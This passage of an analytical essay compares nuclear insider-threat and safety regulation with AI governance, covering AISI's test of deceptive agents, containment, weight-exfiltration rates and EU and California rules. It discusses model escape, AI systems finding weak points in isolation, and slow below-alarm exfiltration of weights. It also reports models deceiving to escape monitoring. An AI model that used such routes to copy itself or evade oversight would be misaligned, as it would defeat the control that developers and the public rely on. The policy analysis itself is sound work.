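A human insider usually has a motive apart from the job, such as money or a grudge. At American reactors in the early 1980s, the NRC blamed suspected tampering on grudges and labour disputes. The agents in AISI's test, however, were trying to do their assigned job. Planners who looked only for signs of disloyalty would miss this kind of insider, because the persistence that makes it a risk also makes it useful.

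The remedies for nuclear insiders and AI systems are more alike than the motives. The NRC spent years deciding how much to rely on locked doors and how much on background checks of employees, and eventually required both. For an AI system, alignment training and testing correspond to background checks, and isolation from other computers corresponds to locked doors. AISI concluded that containment should not depend on the model complying with its limits.

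As in a reactor, the chances that two protections fail multiply only if the failures are independent. Suppose a model attempts something harmful once in 1,000 tasks, and its isolation fails to stop one attempt in 100. Harm would then follow in

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

of tasks, or one in 100,000. But a model capable enough to plan an escape may also be good at finding the weak point in its isolation. If it always found one, the figure would return to one in 1,000. Using a second copy of the same model as a guard may not help much either, because both copies could have the same flaw.

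Investigators can restore a model to the moment before it misbehaved and rerun the situation hundreds of times with small changes, which they cannot do with an employee. However, unlike a single dishonest technician, a flawed model may be doing the work of thousands of people at once.

### What copying does to the comparison

Nuclear material accounting detects theft by looking for missing material. If a thief takes 8 kg of plutonium, the plant's stock falls by 8 kg, although inspectors may struggle to measure the loss. The same method cannot detect the copying of an AI model's weights, because the original stays in place and no material is unaccounted for. Police who recover a stolen copy also cannot know whether it was the only one.

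Defenders therefore have to detect the copying as it happens, which is closer to the work of a plant's guards than to a stocktaking. The size of the file helps them. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte, and the company limits outgoing data to 10 megabytes a second. A complete copy would take

1,000,000 ÷ 10 = 100,000 seconds,

or nearly 28 hours. If an alarm sounds after an hour and staff need two more hours to cut the connection, the thief gets about 11% of the file. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in 2025. A patient thief could instead take one gigabyte a day and hope to stay below the alarm level, as a technician might carry plutonium out a little at a time. This would take almost three years, by which time the model would be out of date.

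None of this helps once a company has published its weights for anyone to download. The proposals in Hatz's review that focus on chips take this problem into account. In a 2024 study, Sastry and colleagues model chip controls on those for uranium and plutonium, because chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. They acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and that published weights, which have no direct nuclear parallel, could undermine the controls.

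### No reactor-years and no inspectors

AI has no agreed unit of risk like the reactor-year, and it is unclear whether to count failures per request, per task or per month of use. Companies also replace their models within months, while a reactor may run for decades.

Khlaaf and Myers West consider the lack of an agreed limit on risk a more basic problem. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed. For critical equipment, engineers use graded standards, the strictest of which allows a protective function to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. No government or international body has set comparable limits for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West object that companies have set their own. The two believe that elected representatives and regulators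 should decide how much risk the public accepts, and that technical experts should only supply the figures.

Their account makes the nuclear precedent look somewhat better than it was. The AEC's early reviewers relied on their own judgement of what hazard was acceptable, and TEPCO estimated the tsunami risk but ignored the result.

AI is easier to measure than a reactor in one respect, because tests can be repeated many times. If a safeguard failed in none of about 30,000 independent trials, a tester could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below one in 10,000. Nobody could safely put a reactor through that many dangerous trials. But the AI result would hold only if the trials resembled real use and the model behaved the same way in both. AISI could not tell exactly when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and it could not yet say how likely such behaviour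 was in other settings.

AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA's inspectors. AISI can test models with their filters switched off because companies trust it and allow it to. The IAEA is in a similar position in safety and security, where it needs an invitation, but in safeguards it has treaty rights to inspect.

### The argument over nuclear analogies

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They fall into four groups: the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. None of these groups is mainly about how safety and security affect each other. Ding's study is one of the few comparisons between AI and nuclear technology that deal with the split between the two.

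Hatz lists the usual objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is harder to see than uranium. Companies lead AI development, while governments controlled early nuclear work. AI also changes quickly, and experts disagree about its risks, though nobody could doubt the power of a nuclear weapon after Hiroshima. Critics including Klyman and Piliero (2024) and Sepasspour (2023) make several of these points, and many authors reject a simple copy of the IAEA for similar reasons.

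Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ. Nuclear history offers concepts such as deterrence and examples of approaches that failed. It also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because governments once took similar ones seriously. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control, failed partly because the Soviet Union thought it would preserve America's lead. Rivals may reject limits on AI for the same reason.

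This defence makes the analogy almost impossible to refute, because a nuclear policy that works for AI counts as a model and one that doesn't counts as a warning. Hatz's method also favours a positive answer. The review includes only works that take a nuclear case seriously and make recommendations, so most of the writers it covers had already decided that the comparison was worth making.

Some individual lessons are more convincing than the general defence. Toby Ord (2022) looked at how Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project. He concluded that an AI developer with security as good as Los Alamos's would still leak its main ideas, and that rivals would stay close behind. The developer should therefore not put off work on controlling a powerful system until just before building it, in the hope that secrecy will give it time. This lesson links security directly to alignment,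 because better protection against theft would give alignment researchers more time.

In April 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West called the parallel between AI and the nuclear arms race largely unfounded, but they wanted AI to meet standards of risk analysis that nuclear engineers developed. They also dismissed much alignment research as speculation about what a model might intend. AISI's test has since weakened that criticism. The institute said that deception by a system pursuing a goal had been "largely theoretical" until recently.

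### Laws and company rules since 2025

Recent rules combine safety and security in substance, though less fully than the nuclear rules do. In July 2025 the European Union published a code of practice that developers of general-purpose AI can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, promise safety measures strong enough to withstand deliberate attempts to get round them, such as jailbreaks, as Qi and colleagues had asked. They also promise to protect model weights from insiders. Under the code, these insider threats include a model that copies out its own weights or commits sabotage.

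California passed a law on advanced AI in September 2025. Large developers must publish a framework that covers both the protection of unreleased weights and the risk that a model will evade human oversight. They must report certain alignment and security incidents to the state through one system, including loss of control over a model and theft of weights, if either causes death or injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception greatly increases the risk of a catastrophe.

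Companies have made similar connections. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. It therefore strengthened its protection against theft of the weights and its filters against dangerous requests at the same time. Either measure would have been much less useful without the other, because a thief with the weights can run the model without filters. But both measures target people who mean harm, so they did not yet link security with alignment.

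Khlaaf and Myers West doubt that such frameworks should use the language of safety engineering. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a nuclear or military project, it shows that the system meets a limit set in advance. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise Google DeepMind's framework for using safety cases to help choose the limit, and other companies for promising to avoid "catastrophe" without defining it.

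The difference between a safety failure and a security failure can also affect who pays. Qi and colleagues suggest that an American company with no safeguards could be liable for harm its model causes. But if the company followed good practice and a user bypassed its safeguards, a court might find that the user, not the company, caused the harm. Nuclear liability laws often avoid this dispute by directing claims to the plant's operator.

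Neither the European code nor the California law has a clear equivalent of section 73.58, the American rule that requires reactor operators to check whether each change could harm safety or security. Safety and security measures could conflict at an AI company. If the security team restricts access to the weights, researchers who need to examine the model for hidden aims may have to wait weeks for permission. If the company publishes its alignment tests so that others can check them, an attacker can study them for weaknesses. Under the current rules, a company can meet its safety and security duties separately without checking for such conflicts.
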